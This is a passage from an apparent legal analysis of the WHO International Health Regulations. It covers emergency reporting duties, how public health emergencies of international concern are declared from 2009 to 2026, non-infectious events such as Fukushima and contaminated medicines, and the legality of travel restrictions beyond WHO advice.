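The flowchart already indicated by 31 December that the cluster should be reported. A confirmed case of SARS would have required a report at once, but officials had only one laboratory result, which turned out to be wrong because the virus was a new relative of SARS. The cluster therefore belonged in the third box, where two "yes" answers were enough to require a report. Seven of the 27 patients were seriously ill, which suggested a serious impact, and the unknown cause made the event unusual. The travel restrictions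 that SARS led to in 2003 support a third "yes". The duty to report did not depend on confirmation that the disease passed between people, which Chinese officials did not give until 20 January.

WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. Chinese officials sent details on 3 January, covering 44 patients. If national officials first learned of the cluster on 31 December, this was about the last day within the combined 72-hour limit. The 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's request had passed a day earlier, and WHO's chronology shows no reply by then. On these dates, China more clearly breached its duty to answer WHO, though the delay was short.

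WHO informed all states and the public on 5 January. The longer delay came afterwards, when China was slow to meet its duty to keep sending information. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but China did not announce a new coronavirus until 9 January, and the genetic sequence, which other countries needed to develop tests, became public only on 11 January. On 13 January, more than two weeks before the Director-General declared an emergency, Thailand reported a case in a traveller from Wuhan, which showed that the disease had crossed a border.

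The open system did better here than the old Regulations had with SARS. WHO knew of the outbreak on the day of the city's statement and had a legal right to ask about it. But WHO still depended on China for the number of patients, the laboratory results and any sign of spread between people, and it could not compel a fuller answer.

In the 2024 amendments, states added "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause" to the third box. The phrase closely describes the Wuhan outbreak, but adding it changes little, because the 2005 text already required states to apply the four questions to events of unknown cause. States could have put such clusters in the first box, which would have made every one automatically reportable. That would have left less room for delay, but states would also have had to report many pneumonias that a laboratory would explain within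 days.

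## How the Director-General declares an emergency

Once WHO learns of an event from a government or any other source, the Director-General alone decides whether it is a PHEIC. Under Articles 12, 48 and 49 of the Regulations, the affected state and a committee of experts give their views, but neither can block a declaration.

### The steps of the procedure

When the Director-General thinks that a PHEIC is occurring, he or she first consults the state where it is happening. If that state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The Director-General then decides, so a government that opposes a declaration cannot prevent it by stalling.

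The Director-General chooses the committee's members for each event, mainly from a standing roster of experts. Each state can choose one expert for the roster, and the committee should include at least one person nominated by the affected state. The Director-General also sets the agenda, supplies the information and proposes the recommendations. The affected state may present its views to the committee but may not ask to postpone the meeting to do so. The committee writes a brief summary after each meeting.

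The Regulations contain no voting rule for the Emergency Committee. The Review Committee, a separate body that advises on amendments, decides by majority, and members who disagree can add their own views to its report. The Emergency Committee meets in private, and outsiders learn only part of its reasoning. The 2024 amendments opened the process slightly by requiring the Director-General to tell states who sat on the committee and what evidence supports the recommendations.

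Before deciding, the Director-General must consider five matters:

- information from the affected state;
- the decision instrument in Annex 2, with its four questions;
- the committee's advice;
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information;
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

Article 12 does not rank these. The legal test is still the definition of a PHEIC in Article 1. The Director-General ends a PHEIC by much the same procedure, once the event no longer meets that definition.

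### What a declaration changes

Legally, a declaration changes more for WHO than for governments. The Director-General must issue non-binding temporary recommendations. The declaration also allows WHO to share with all states what the affected government reported in confidence. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must coordinate the international response and help states obtain vaccines, tests and medicines. States have to support this work only as far as their own laws and resources allow.

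A declaration does not allow WHO to enter a country, close a border or order a lockdown. It also gives governments no new powers over their own citizens, because those powers come from national law. States can restrict travel without a declaration, since Article 43 lets them respond to a specific public health risk, within limits.

The practical effects can be larger. A declaration attracts money and attention, but it can also lead other countries to impose travel and trade restrictions on the affected state. Some organisations tie their plans to it. When the Director-General declared a PHEIC over Ebola in May 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) announced in *Day Zero* (2026) that the countdown had begun for its 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days.

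### The declarations and refusals since 2009

Directors-General had declared nine PHEICs by November 2026, all of them for infectious diseases.

| Disease | Declared | Ended | Full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | 150 by November 2026 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 19 |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9 |
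| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9 |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 12 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | 6 by November 2026 |

The polio event is hard to call "extraordinary" after twelve years. According to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026), Afghanistan and Pakistan had recorded only four cases of wild polio that year when the committee unanimously advised keeping the emergency in place. The committee was concerned that eradication could still fail, because environmental samples showed that the virus was still circulating and crossing the border between the two countries. The Director-General extended the temporary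 recommendations for another three months from 21 August. Under Article 15, such recommendations may not continue beyond the second Health Assembly after the declaration. Counted from the 2014 declaration, the polio recommendations passed that limit more than a decade ago.

Three other committees met about outbreaks that were never declared PHEICs. One met about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, between 2013 and 2015, one about yellow fever in 2016, and one about Ebola in the Congolese province of Équateur in 2018. Hemmat and Amri (2025) report two of the reasons given for not declaring MERS an emergency: nobody had established that it passed between people, and the outbreaks seemed largely confined to healthcare settings.

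The best-known refusals came during the Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. The committee advised against a declaration at its first three meetings. By the third, in June 2019, patients had crossed into Uganda, and the committee accepted that this was international spread. It called the outbreak extraordinary but thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month later it changed its advice, mainly because Goma, a city of two million people, had its first case. According to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*, the outbreak infected 3,481 people and killed 2,299.

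### Deciding without the committee

In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC without the committee's backing. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, was spreading in dozens of countries where it had rarely or never occurred. The committee advised against a declaration in June, and when it met again on 21 July its members could not agree. Tedros later told reporters that nine had been against and six in favour. He declared the PHEIC on 23 July.

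Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe. Some also feared that a declaration would stigmatise men who have sex with men, who made up most of the patients. Supporters argued that the outbreak met the definition. Tedros explained his decision by going through the five factors in Article 12. He acknowledged that the committee had not agreed and that the evidence left many questions unanswered.

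He acted within his powers, and I think his supporters had the better legal argument. The definition does not require a disease to be severe, and stigma is not part of the test, though it is a good reason for WHO to announce its decisions carefully. The case also shows how little the committee can restrain a determined Director-General, and states cannot appeal a declaration. Directors-General have rarely used this freedom. They could have declared an emergency over Ebola in June 2019, or over COVID-19 a week earlier than they did, but both times they waited for the committee.

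In May 2026 Tedros declared the Ebola emergency before convening a committee, which he said no Director-General had done before for a PHEIC (WHO, 2026). He had first consulted the health ministers of the two affected countries, and he cited the need for urgent action.

The legal basis is slightly awkward because Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice, and the committee had not yet given any. But when the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the article requires him to consult the committee only about recommendations. The best reading is probably that he must consider its advice on the declaration only if it has given any. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). WHO had published informal advice with the declaration, but it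 had to wait for that meeting before issuing formal temporary recommendations, which it did on 22 May.

### How consistently committees have applied the criteria

Hemmat and Amri studied 101 statements that ten emergency committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with events that became PHEICs. One researcher coded each statement by hand, without a fixed list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes.

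Emergency committees have given different reasons in similar cases. The influenza committee supported a declaration at its first meeting in 2009, although it said it needed more information. At the time, WHO's separate scale of pandemic phases was still at a level that did not indicate sustained spread between people. The MERS committee treated doubt about such spread as a reason not to support a declaration. The first COVID-19 meeting ended without a declaration even though the committee knew the virus was passing between people.

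Committees were also inconsistent in how they used the word "extraordinary". They did not use it when they supported declarations for influenza and COVID-19, but later justified ending both emergencies by saying the events were no longer extraordinary or unusual. During the Ebola outbreak of 2018–2020, the committee used the word while still advising against a declaration.

Hemmat and Amri describe two earlier studies that reached similar conclusions. Mullen and colleagues examined 66 statements, from the 2009 pandemic to the early days of COVID-19, and found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an event had met. Worsnop and colleagues examined recommendations on travel and trade up to April 2023 and found many hard to interpret or to connect to states' duties under the Regulations.

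These studies are better evidence of poor explanations than of wrong decisions. Public statements leave out most of what members discussed, and two outbreaks that look alike in a summary may have differed in important ways. Hemmat and Amri also relied on a single coder. But these limits don't easily account for the June 2019 refusal, because the committee accepted that Ebola was an extraordinary event that had spread internationally. It refused on the grounds that recommendations would add little, which is not a criterion in the definition. One reason it gave for changing its mind a month later, that a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts", is not in the definition either.

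Hemmat and Amri found that statements since COVID-19 have been more detailed and have more often discussed all three parts of the definition. They still want WHO to adopt a standard interpretation of the criteria.

The Ebola declaration of 2026 follows the newer style. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives separate reasons for each part:

- **Extraordinary event:** Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus.
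- **Risk to other states:** Two people who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital.
- **Coordinated response:** Countries needed to work together to find out how far the disease had spread and to scale up control measures.

This is much clearer than the 2009 statements, though it still does not define "extraordinary". It combines the likely size of the outbreak, uncertainty, armed conflict and the lack of a vaccine without indicating whether any one alone would have been enough.

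### Too many declarations, or too late

The Director-General has declared nine emergencies in the nineteen years since the 2005 Regulations took effect, even though a great many outbreaks arguably meet the open definition. National officials who apply Annex 2 flag many events that turn out not to matter, but this has not led to many PHEICs. The main complaint of overuse concerns the 2009 influenza, which proved milder than many had feared.

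Delay has been the more serious problem. WHO knew of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August, after the virus had spread through Liberia and Sierra Leone and reached Nigeria. That epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. In the next large outbreak, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency.

The open criteria are partly to blame for late declarations, because they set no point at which the Director-General must act. A rule that made any Ebola outbreak a PHEIC once it crossed a border would have brought the 2019 declaration forward by about a month. A rule of this kind would not have helped with Zika or COVID-19, because no drafter would have listed either disease. It might also have made governments more reluctant to report a small outbreak near a border, because they would expect travel bans to follow.

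A quick declaration does not guarantee success either. In 2026 Tedros acted two days after the outbreak became official, but the virus had been spreading undetected. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. Daily Sabah reports that infections and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic. Fighting kept health workers away from patients, supplies failed to reach several areas, and some staff had gone unpaid since August. The early declaration may have helped, but it could not solve these problems.

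### The pandemic emergency and the rejected early alert

The pandemic emergency, the higher level that the 2024 amendments added, is reserved for communicable diseases. A PHEIC of this kind must also meet four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
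- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must apply, but the words "at high risk" let the Director-General declare an emergency before hospitals fill up. COVID-19 would arguably have qualified well before most countries had many patients.

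Only an infectious disease can cause a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert. A poison or a radiation leak can in principle cause a PHEIC, but it cannot cause a pandemic emergency, even if the contamination reaches dozens of countries and overwhelms their hospitals. This restriction follows from the ordinary meaning of "pandemic", but it leaves the system with no way to signal that a chemical or radiological disaster is worse than an ordinary PHEIC.

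The Director-General uses the same procedure for both levels and, after declaring a PHEIC, must decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The legal consequences within the Regulations are almost identical, because most of the relevant articles apply to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", so the new level is mainly a stronger signal. Tedros first had to make this decision about a new PHEIC in May 2026, when he concluded that the Ebola epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. At the time, WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low worldwide.

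States rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a level below the PHEIC for events that did not qualify as a PHEIC but called for WHO recommendations. Such an alert would have addressed the delays more directly than the pandemic emergency does. In 2018 the Director-General could have used it for Ebola while the committee was still unwilling to support a PHEIC. But committees might have settled for the alert when an event warranted a PHEIC, and nervous governments might have responded to either with travel bans.

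Several countries also proposed regional alerts that the Director-General or the heads of WHO's regional offices could declare. An expert committee advising on the amendments urged states to consider what these would add, since Directors-General had already declared PHEICs for outbreaks largely confined to one region. The committee worried that more kinds of alert would divide a system already under strain.

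### Africa CDC's separate power to declare

Africa already has a regional alert outside the Regulations. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security. The slow response to Ebola in West Africa hastened the agency's creation. Unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines later strengthened the case for giving it this power, which it received in 2022.

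Africa CDC first used the power on 13 August 2024, over an upsurge of mpox in more than a dozen African countries. Its head, Jean Kaseya, argued that Africa should act by itself instead of relying on WHO. The Director-General declared a PHEIC the next day. Africa CDC may have put pressure on WHO, but the order of the two declarations does not prove it, because the Director-General had announced a week earlier that he would convene a committee.

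The agency's test is even more open than WHO's. Its statute requires close consultation with the affected states but does not define an emergency or set criteria for one. The experts who advised on mpox defined one themselves as a significant event that puts other countries at risk and needs immediate action across the continent. They also drew up criteria in nine areas, including the severity of the disease, the strain on health systems and public fear. Because these criteria are not in the statute, a future group could change them during an outbreak.

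Neither WHO nor Africa CDC has the money or staff to guarantee a rapid supply of vaccines and health workers, so they still depend on each other and on donors. In September 2024 they adopted a joint plan for mpox with a single budget. When Ebola spread in May 2026, WHO declared an emergency first, and IPPS reported that Africa CDC was still consulting its experts on whether to do the same.

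## Chemical, radiological and other non-infectious events in practice

All nine PHEICs have been for infectious diseases. Emergency Committees also discussed three other infectious disease outbreaks that did not lead to a declaration. The Regulations cover harm from any source, including poisons, radiation and natural disasters, but no committee has met about a non-infectious event. This all-hazards scope has mattered mainly at the earlier stages, when WHO hears of an event, checks it and warns governments.

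WHO's analysts search for every kind of event in much the same way. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how the analysts scan news sites, social media, government websites and messages from partners, including alerts about natural disasters. If a report looks credible, they ask national authorities or WHO's local staff to confirm it. They then assess the event, whether it is an unexplained fever or a chemical spill, against the criteria in Annex 2's four questions.

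### What WHO has recorded

WHO logs these events in an internal database. WHO (2022) counted 7,321 entries worldwide from 2001 to 2020. It classed 5,013 of them as substantiated, meaning that someone had confirmed a hazard or found more patients than normal.

| Type of hazard | Substantiated events, 2001–2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4,018 | 80.2% |
| Animal disease that can harm people | 266 | 5.3% |
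| Natural disaster | 238 | 4.7% |
| Food safety | 236 | 4.7% |
| Other, including radiological | 106 | 2.1% |
| Medicines and other medical products | 76 | 1.5% |
| Chemical | 73 | 1.5% |

Chemical, food and product events together make up 7.7 per cent of the total. WHO grouped radiological events with nutritional deficiencies, social causes and unidentified hazards, so they have no separate figure. Even if all 106 events in that group had been radiological, the combined share would be below 10 per cent.

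These figures do not show how often states reported such events under Article 6, because the count starts six years before the 2005 Regulations took effect and also includes events that WHO staff find themselves, that a government wants help with, or that could damage WHO's reputation. Some national records do not show it either. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* sorts Australia's events by hazard, but the researchers could not tell which ones the country had passed on to WHO.

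Later counts look similar. *Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture* (Saad Duque, Greene-Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports 365 events for 2023, 79 per cent of them infectious. Down To Earth's *Africa reported 30% of global acute public health events* puts the infectious share for 2022 above 80 per cent, disasters at 7 per cent and every other type of hazard at 4.6 per cent or less.

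Infectious disease probably dominates partly because health officials are better at finding it. Food safety accounted for 13 per cent of the substantiated events in WHO's European region and 7 per cent in the Americas, but only 1 per cent in Africa. WHO attributes the difference partly to well-established food alert networks. Over twenty years, there were 41 events involving medical products in the Americas, 16 in Europe and two in Africa. Africa probably had fewer laboratories and regulators able to detect a bad batch, rather than safer medicines.

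### Who watches for chemicals and radiation

Annex 1 requires every state to build core capacities for detecting and responding to events. According to the US CDC, states must assess their own capacities every year, while evaluation by outside experts is voluntary. But a health ministry can be good at finding cholera and still have no way of learning about a chemical leak, which a factory inspector or the fire service may notice first.

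*Mapping the global public health intelligence landscape* surveyed 132 teams that look for health threats. Of these, 95 per cent monitored communicable diseases and 61 per cent food safety, but only 31 per cent covered chemical and nuclear hazards as well as biological ones. This suggests that many of the teams that would raise the alarm over an outbreak would not raise it over a chemical or radioactive leak, although some may have left those hazards to another agency in their country.

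National law can create the same gap. *Assessment of core capacities for the International Health Regulations* found that in Uganda in 2009, two years after the Regulations took effect, the law did not oblige public health officers to report chemical or radiological hazards. The country's list of notifiable diseases also omitted smallpox, SARS and new subtypes of influenza, three of the four diseases that states must always report under the Regulations.

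### The duty to pass an event on

Many non-infectious events are mainly the responsibility of another international body. The 2005 text of Article 6 required WHO to pass relevant notifications immediately to only one such body, the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2024 amendments extended the duty to any other competent intergovernmental organisation, so a notification about nerve gas could now go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

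WHO's duty under Article 6 to inform the IAEA applies only to notifications from states. If WHO learns of a leak from a newspaper, Article 11 applies instead, and it requires WHO to send information to relevant organisations only "as appropriate". The Regulations bind states and WHO, not the IAEA, so any duty of the IAEA to tell WHO about an accident has to come from a separate arrangement.

After WHO passes an event to the body mainly responsible for it, Article 14 requires WHO to coordinate with that body and lets WHO continue to give health advice. This division makes sense because repairing a reactor and running a cancer screening programme require different expertise. But a government may hesitate to notify WHO of a suspicious poisoning if it expects the report to reach a weapons inspectorate. Critics of the draft Regulations had a similar worry about reports reaching the Security Council.

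WHO also meets such bodies outside emergencies. In July 2024 its advisory group on health and security met representatives of the chemical weapons organisation, the UN disarmament office, the World Organisation for Animal Health and Interpol.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down and released radioactive material into the air and sea. Japan's nuclear regulator told the IAEA on 11 March that the plant was on heightened alert.

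The main legal channel for such an accident was the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a government to report a release that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The IAEA collected technical data from Japan and passed it to other governments. WHO dealt with the health questions, such as whether food and water were safe, who should take iodine tablets and whether people could travel to Japan. In 2013 WHO published an assessment of the long-term risks. It expected no observable rise in cancer rates in Japan as a whole or abroad, but estimated higher risks for people in the most contaminated places, especially those exposed as infants.

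The accident was clearly reportable under the decision instrument. It was both serious and unusual, which was enough to require a report, and it also carried an obvious risk of trade restrictions. It is less clear whether it was a PHEIC. Monitoring stations in North America and Europe detected traces of radioactive material, but far too little to harm anyone, so contaminated food was the more plausible danger to other countries.

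Food was also where the Regulations could have added most. Dozens of governments restricted imports from Japan, some for many years. After a declaration, WHO could have issued formal temporary recommendations on which checks were reasonable, but it could give advice without a declaration, and it did. For the accident itself, the Regulations mostly duplicated a channel that already worked.

### Melamine in Chinese milk, 2008

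Melamine is an industrial chemical that contains a lot of nitrogen. Suppliers in China added it to watered-down milk to make the milk appear higher in protein, which a common test estimates from nitrogen. Babies who drank formula made from the milk developed kidney stones. By the Chinese government's count, nearly 300,000 children fell ill and six died.

The dairy company Sanlu told officials in the city of Shijiazhuang about the contamination at the start of August 2008, but the officials did not inform the provincial government until September. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned part of Sanlu, alerted its own government, which then contacted Beijing. The public learned of the contamination on 11 September.

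The Regulations had been in force for over a year, and a cluster of kidney stones in babies was both serious and unusual, so China would have had to report it even if none of the milk had left the country. But the information stopped in a city office, so the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO had not started. The local officials should have passed the information upwards at once, but no outside body could have enforced that duty without knowing about the case.

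Once the contamination was public, much of the international communication went through the International Food Safety Authorities Network (INFOSAN). WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run the network, which links the officials responsible for food safety in each country. They used it to spread information on the affected products so that importing countries could test and withdraw them. INFOSAN reached the people who could remove products from sale, but states take part in it voluntarily, so the legal duty came from the Regulations.

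*Obligations to Report Outbreaks of Foodborne Disease under the International Health Regulations*, published in the same year, describes the two systems as complementary. It examined 14 outbreaks from imported food and found grounds for reporting six under the Regulations, though three of those came from a single contamination of frozen oysters. The other eight could still matter to a neighbouring country that had bought the same product. Article 9 covers part of this gap. Under it, a state that finds a dangerous import should, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours, whether or not the event passes the test in Annex 2.

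Most food incidents reach INFOSAN through channels other than WHO's. WHO's *INFOSAN Quarterly Summary, 2023 #4* reports that in the last quarter of 2023, 41 per cent came through the European Union's food alert system, 40 per cent from the network's own members and 19 per cent through WHO's various channels.

A later case involving contaminated infant formula spread widely without becoming a PHEIC. From December 2025, countries traced recalled batches that contained cereulide, a toxin made by bacteria. By 25 February 2026, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, 99 countries and territories had received some of the formula, and ten countries had reported 144 suspected and confirmed cases. WHO rated the public health risk as moderate. The toxin had crossed borders, but countries could limit the harm by withdrawing the product, which they cannot do with a virus.

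### Toxic cough syrups from 2022

In 2022 doctors in The Gambia saw young children with sudden kidney failure, and about 70 of them died. On 5 October WHO issued a public alert that four syrups from an Indian manufacturer contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial chemicals that can end up in medicine when a manufacturer uses a contaminated or counterfeit solvent. Indonesia and Uzbekistan soon reported deaths from other syrups. By January 2023 WHO had linked more than 300 deaths in the three countries to such products, and at least seven countries had reported confirmed or suspected contamination.

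WHO issued its warnings as medical product alerts, part of its system for tracking substandard and falsified medicines. That system predates the outbreak and does not depend on a PHEIC. An alert names the product, the manufacturer and, where known, the batch, so that a regulator or pharmacist can act immediately. WHO can also send the warning through the Regulations' secure website for governments, where it posted nine announcements about falsified medical products in 2020.

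The Regulations also applied, because the deaths in The Gambia were serious and unusual and the product had come from abroad. India arguably had something to report too, even though the children fell ill elsewhere, because contamination in a factory already counts as an event.

But they could not settle what had happened in the factory. India's government said its own tests of samples from the manufacturer had found no contamination, contradicting the results behind WHO's alert. The Regulations let WHO ask India for information and offer help, but the powers to inspect the plant and order a recall belong to national medicines regulators.

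A declaration would have drawn more attention to the problem, and there was a case for one, since people in several countries were unknowingly giving children poisonous syrups. But Indonesia's syrups were made locally, unlike The Gambia's, and the poisonings may have been separate events with a similar cause. The definition of a PHEIC refers to "an extraordinary event" without specifying when several events count as one.

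### The call to declare a climate emergency

In October 2023 more than 200 medical journals published an editorial asking WHO to declare the climate and nature crisis a PHEIC by the Health Assembly of May 2024. Kamran Abbasi, editor of The BMJ, and his co-authors argued that climate change and the loss of species worsen each other and damage health through heat, hunger and infectious disease. They objected that governments deal with the two problems in separate UN negotiations, and hoped a declaration would make them act on both together.

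The editorial relied on a summary of the test that WHO uses. Under that summary, an emergency is serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected, affects health beyond one country and may need immediate international action. Abbasi and his co-authors conceded that the crisis was neither sudden nor unexpected but argued that it was serious and unusual. The summary is looser than the law because it leaves out the international spread of disease, and it is hard to describe a warming atmosphere as the spread of disease.

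Supporters can point to the long-running polio emergency, which is not sudden either. They can also argue that warming helps mosquitoes carry dengue and malaria into new areas. In the African region, WHO classed 56 per cent of public health emergencies between 2001 and 2021 as climate related. Over almost the same period, its event database recorded 90 per cent of substantiated events in Africa as infectious. The two sets of events may not match exactly, but the figures suggest that many of the climate-related emergencies were disease outbreaks.

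That overlap also weakens the case for a declaration, because the Director-General can already declare a PHEIC over an outbreak that climate change helped cause. A declaration about the climate itself would have to come with temporary recommendations, which are better suited to ports and airports than to power stations. It is also hard to say when such an emergency would end, and governments might pay less attention to the next declaration if one were permanently in force.

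WHO made no declaration by the May 2024 deadline and convened no committee on the subject. At that meeting, the Assembly adopted a resolution on climate change and health that committed WHO to work on the problem without treating it as a PHEIC.

WHO has another way of mobilising staff and money for emergencies that do not fit the definition. It grades emergencies by the amount of support they need, whatever their cause, and gave its top grade to the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria on 7 February 2023, the day after it struck. WHO's *Public health emergencies* (2024) counts 72 graded emergencies during 2023. Fifteen had the top grade at the end of the year, and twelve of these were mainly humanitarian crises caused by conflict, climate change or natural disaster. One was a drought across eight countries in the Horn of Africa. WHO also released US$79 million that year from a contingency fund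 that it can use without declaring a PHEIC. But its emergencies programme entered 2024 with 70 per cent of its US$1.2 billion base budget for the next two years unfunded. A climate declaration would not have fixed this shortage by itself.

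## WHO advice on travel and trade, and why states depart from it

In every PHEIC, WHO advises other states on how to treat travellers and goods from the affected country. This advice and the conditions in Article 43 replaced the fixed limits of 1951, which had failed to protect Peru and India from excessive bans. The new rules have not worked much better. Many states went beyond WHO's advice in 2009, 2014, 2020, 2021 and 2026, and the Regulations set no penalty for doing so.

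### Temporary and standing recommendations

Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Article 18 lists what they may contain. For travellers, the options range from no measures to refusing entry to people who are ill or may have been exposed, with vaccination and quarantine in between. For goods, they range from inspection to destruction. WHO can therefore recommend restrictions as well as warn against them. Since 2014, for example, it has advised countries from which polio is spreading to vaccinate residents before they travel abroad.

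Under Article 17, the Director-General must consider, when making recommendations, the evidence, the views of the states directly concerned, and whether a milder measure would protect people equally well. Since the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must also consider the need to keep health workers travelling and food and medicine moving.

Standing recommendations, under Article 16, address a specific, continuing risk and can be issued without an emergency. The Director-General consults the Review Committee instead of the Emergency Committee about them, and submits them to the next Health Assembly. WHO issued the first ones in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox, after both emergencies had ended.

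Article 1 defines both kinds as "non-binding advice". Binding recommendations would have let one official set border policy for nearly 200 states within days, and governments had already rejected binding arbitration, a milder idea. Advice is also easier to issue early, when there is little evidence, and to revise later.

WHO's recommendations are not binding, but they have some legal effect. A state that does more than WHO recommends must meet the conditions in Article 43, though doing less does not by itself break the Regulations.

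### What Article 43 allows

Paragraph 1 permits a state to take an additional health measure against a specific public health risk or a PHEIC if the measure protects health at least as well as WHO's recommendations. The state may also take some measures that other articles forbid, such as refusing to let a ship dock. But the measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than "reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of health protection".

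The article does not specify who decides what level is appropriate. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health uses a similar phrase and lets each member choose its own level. If Article 43 works the same way, a government that wants no imported cases can justify harsher measures than one that would accept a few. If WHO sets the level, states have much less discretion. The first reading fits the text better, because paragraph 1 expressly allows more protection than WHO recommends.

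Under paragraph 2, a state must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence of a risk to health, and any specific guidance from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on other available information instead of waiting for proof. It must take WHO's guidance seriously but does not have to follow it, because otherwise the permission in paragraph 1 would be pointless.

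Paragraphs 3 and 5 add duties for measures that significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry or departure to people or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The state must inform WHO within 48 hours of starting such a measure, unless a WHO recommendation already covers it. It must also give WHO its public health reasons and the scientific information behind them, which WHO then shares with other states.

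WHO can ask the state to reconsider under paragraph 4. The state must review the measure within three months, taking WHO's advice into account, and any affected country may ask for consultations. None of these steps suspends the measure, and a government that complies with them all can still keep it in place.

### Pork, visas and closed borders, 2009 to 2020

When a new H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, WHO advised against closing borders or restricting travel. But about twenty countries, including China and Russia, banned pork or live pigs from affected countries, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork. WHO, the World Trade Organization and the international bodies for food and animal health said jointly that the bans were unjustified. Argentina, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru suspended flights to or from Mexico. China confined some 70 Mexican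 travellers, many without symptoms, until Mexico sent a plane for them. In *The economic impact of H1N1 on Mexico's tourist and pork sectors* (2013), Rassy and Smith estimated that Mexico lost around US$2.8 billion in tourism over five months. Many tourists would have stayed away for fear of infection even without official bans.

In August 2014 WHO advised against any general ban on travel or trade with the West African countries that had Ebola. Rhymer and Speare (2017), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched online for the measures taken by each of the 196 States Parties and compared them with this advice. They found that 58 states, about 30 per cent, had exceeded or disregarded it, most often by refusing entry to foreigners who had recently been in an affected country. The number may be higher, because an online search can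 miss unpublicised measures. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response put the share at nearly a quarter.

Australia and Canada were among the 58, and both stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. Canada had protested in 2003 when WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto because of SARS. Several airlines also stopped flying to West Africa. The Regulations bind states, not companies, so an airline can isolate a country without any government breaking Article 43.

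On 30 January 2020 the Emergency Committee did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade over COVID-19. The next day the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had been in China in the previous 14 days, and Australia followed on 1 February. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported to WHO measures that significantly interfered with traffic, including visa restrictions and quarantine. By late April the UN's tourism agency found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked.

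### The dispute over whether the restrictions were legal

Sixteen global health lawyers argued in The Lancet that many of these restrictions broke the Regulations (Habibi, Burci et al., 2020). Their article, *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak*, appeared on 13 February, when most known cases were still in China. They argued that neither science nor WHO supported the restrictions, and that countries had less harmful options. They also cited Article 3, which requires states to respect human rights when they apply the Regulations. They said that restrictions imposed as a precaution did not make countries safer and would discourage other countries from reporting outbreaks.

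Von Tigerstrom and Wilson (2020) disagreed in *COVID-19 travel restrictions and the International Health Regulations (2005)*. They argued that Article 43 allows for restrictions that go further than WHO advises, so exceeding the advice does not in itself break the Regulations. Whether a restriction is lawful depends on the evidence and the alternatives at the time, and in early 2020 the evidence was uncertain.

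Von Tigerstrom and Wilson had the better reading of the text, because if every departure from WHO's advice were unlawful, the advice would in effect be binding. WHO also weakened the argument that travel restrictions generally breached the Regulations when it accepted, on 29 February 2020, that restrictions might be justified at the start of an outbreak to gain time, "even if only a few days".

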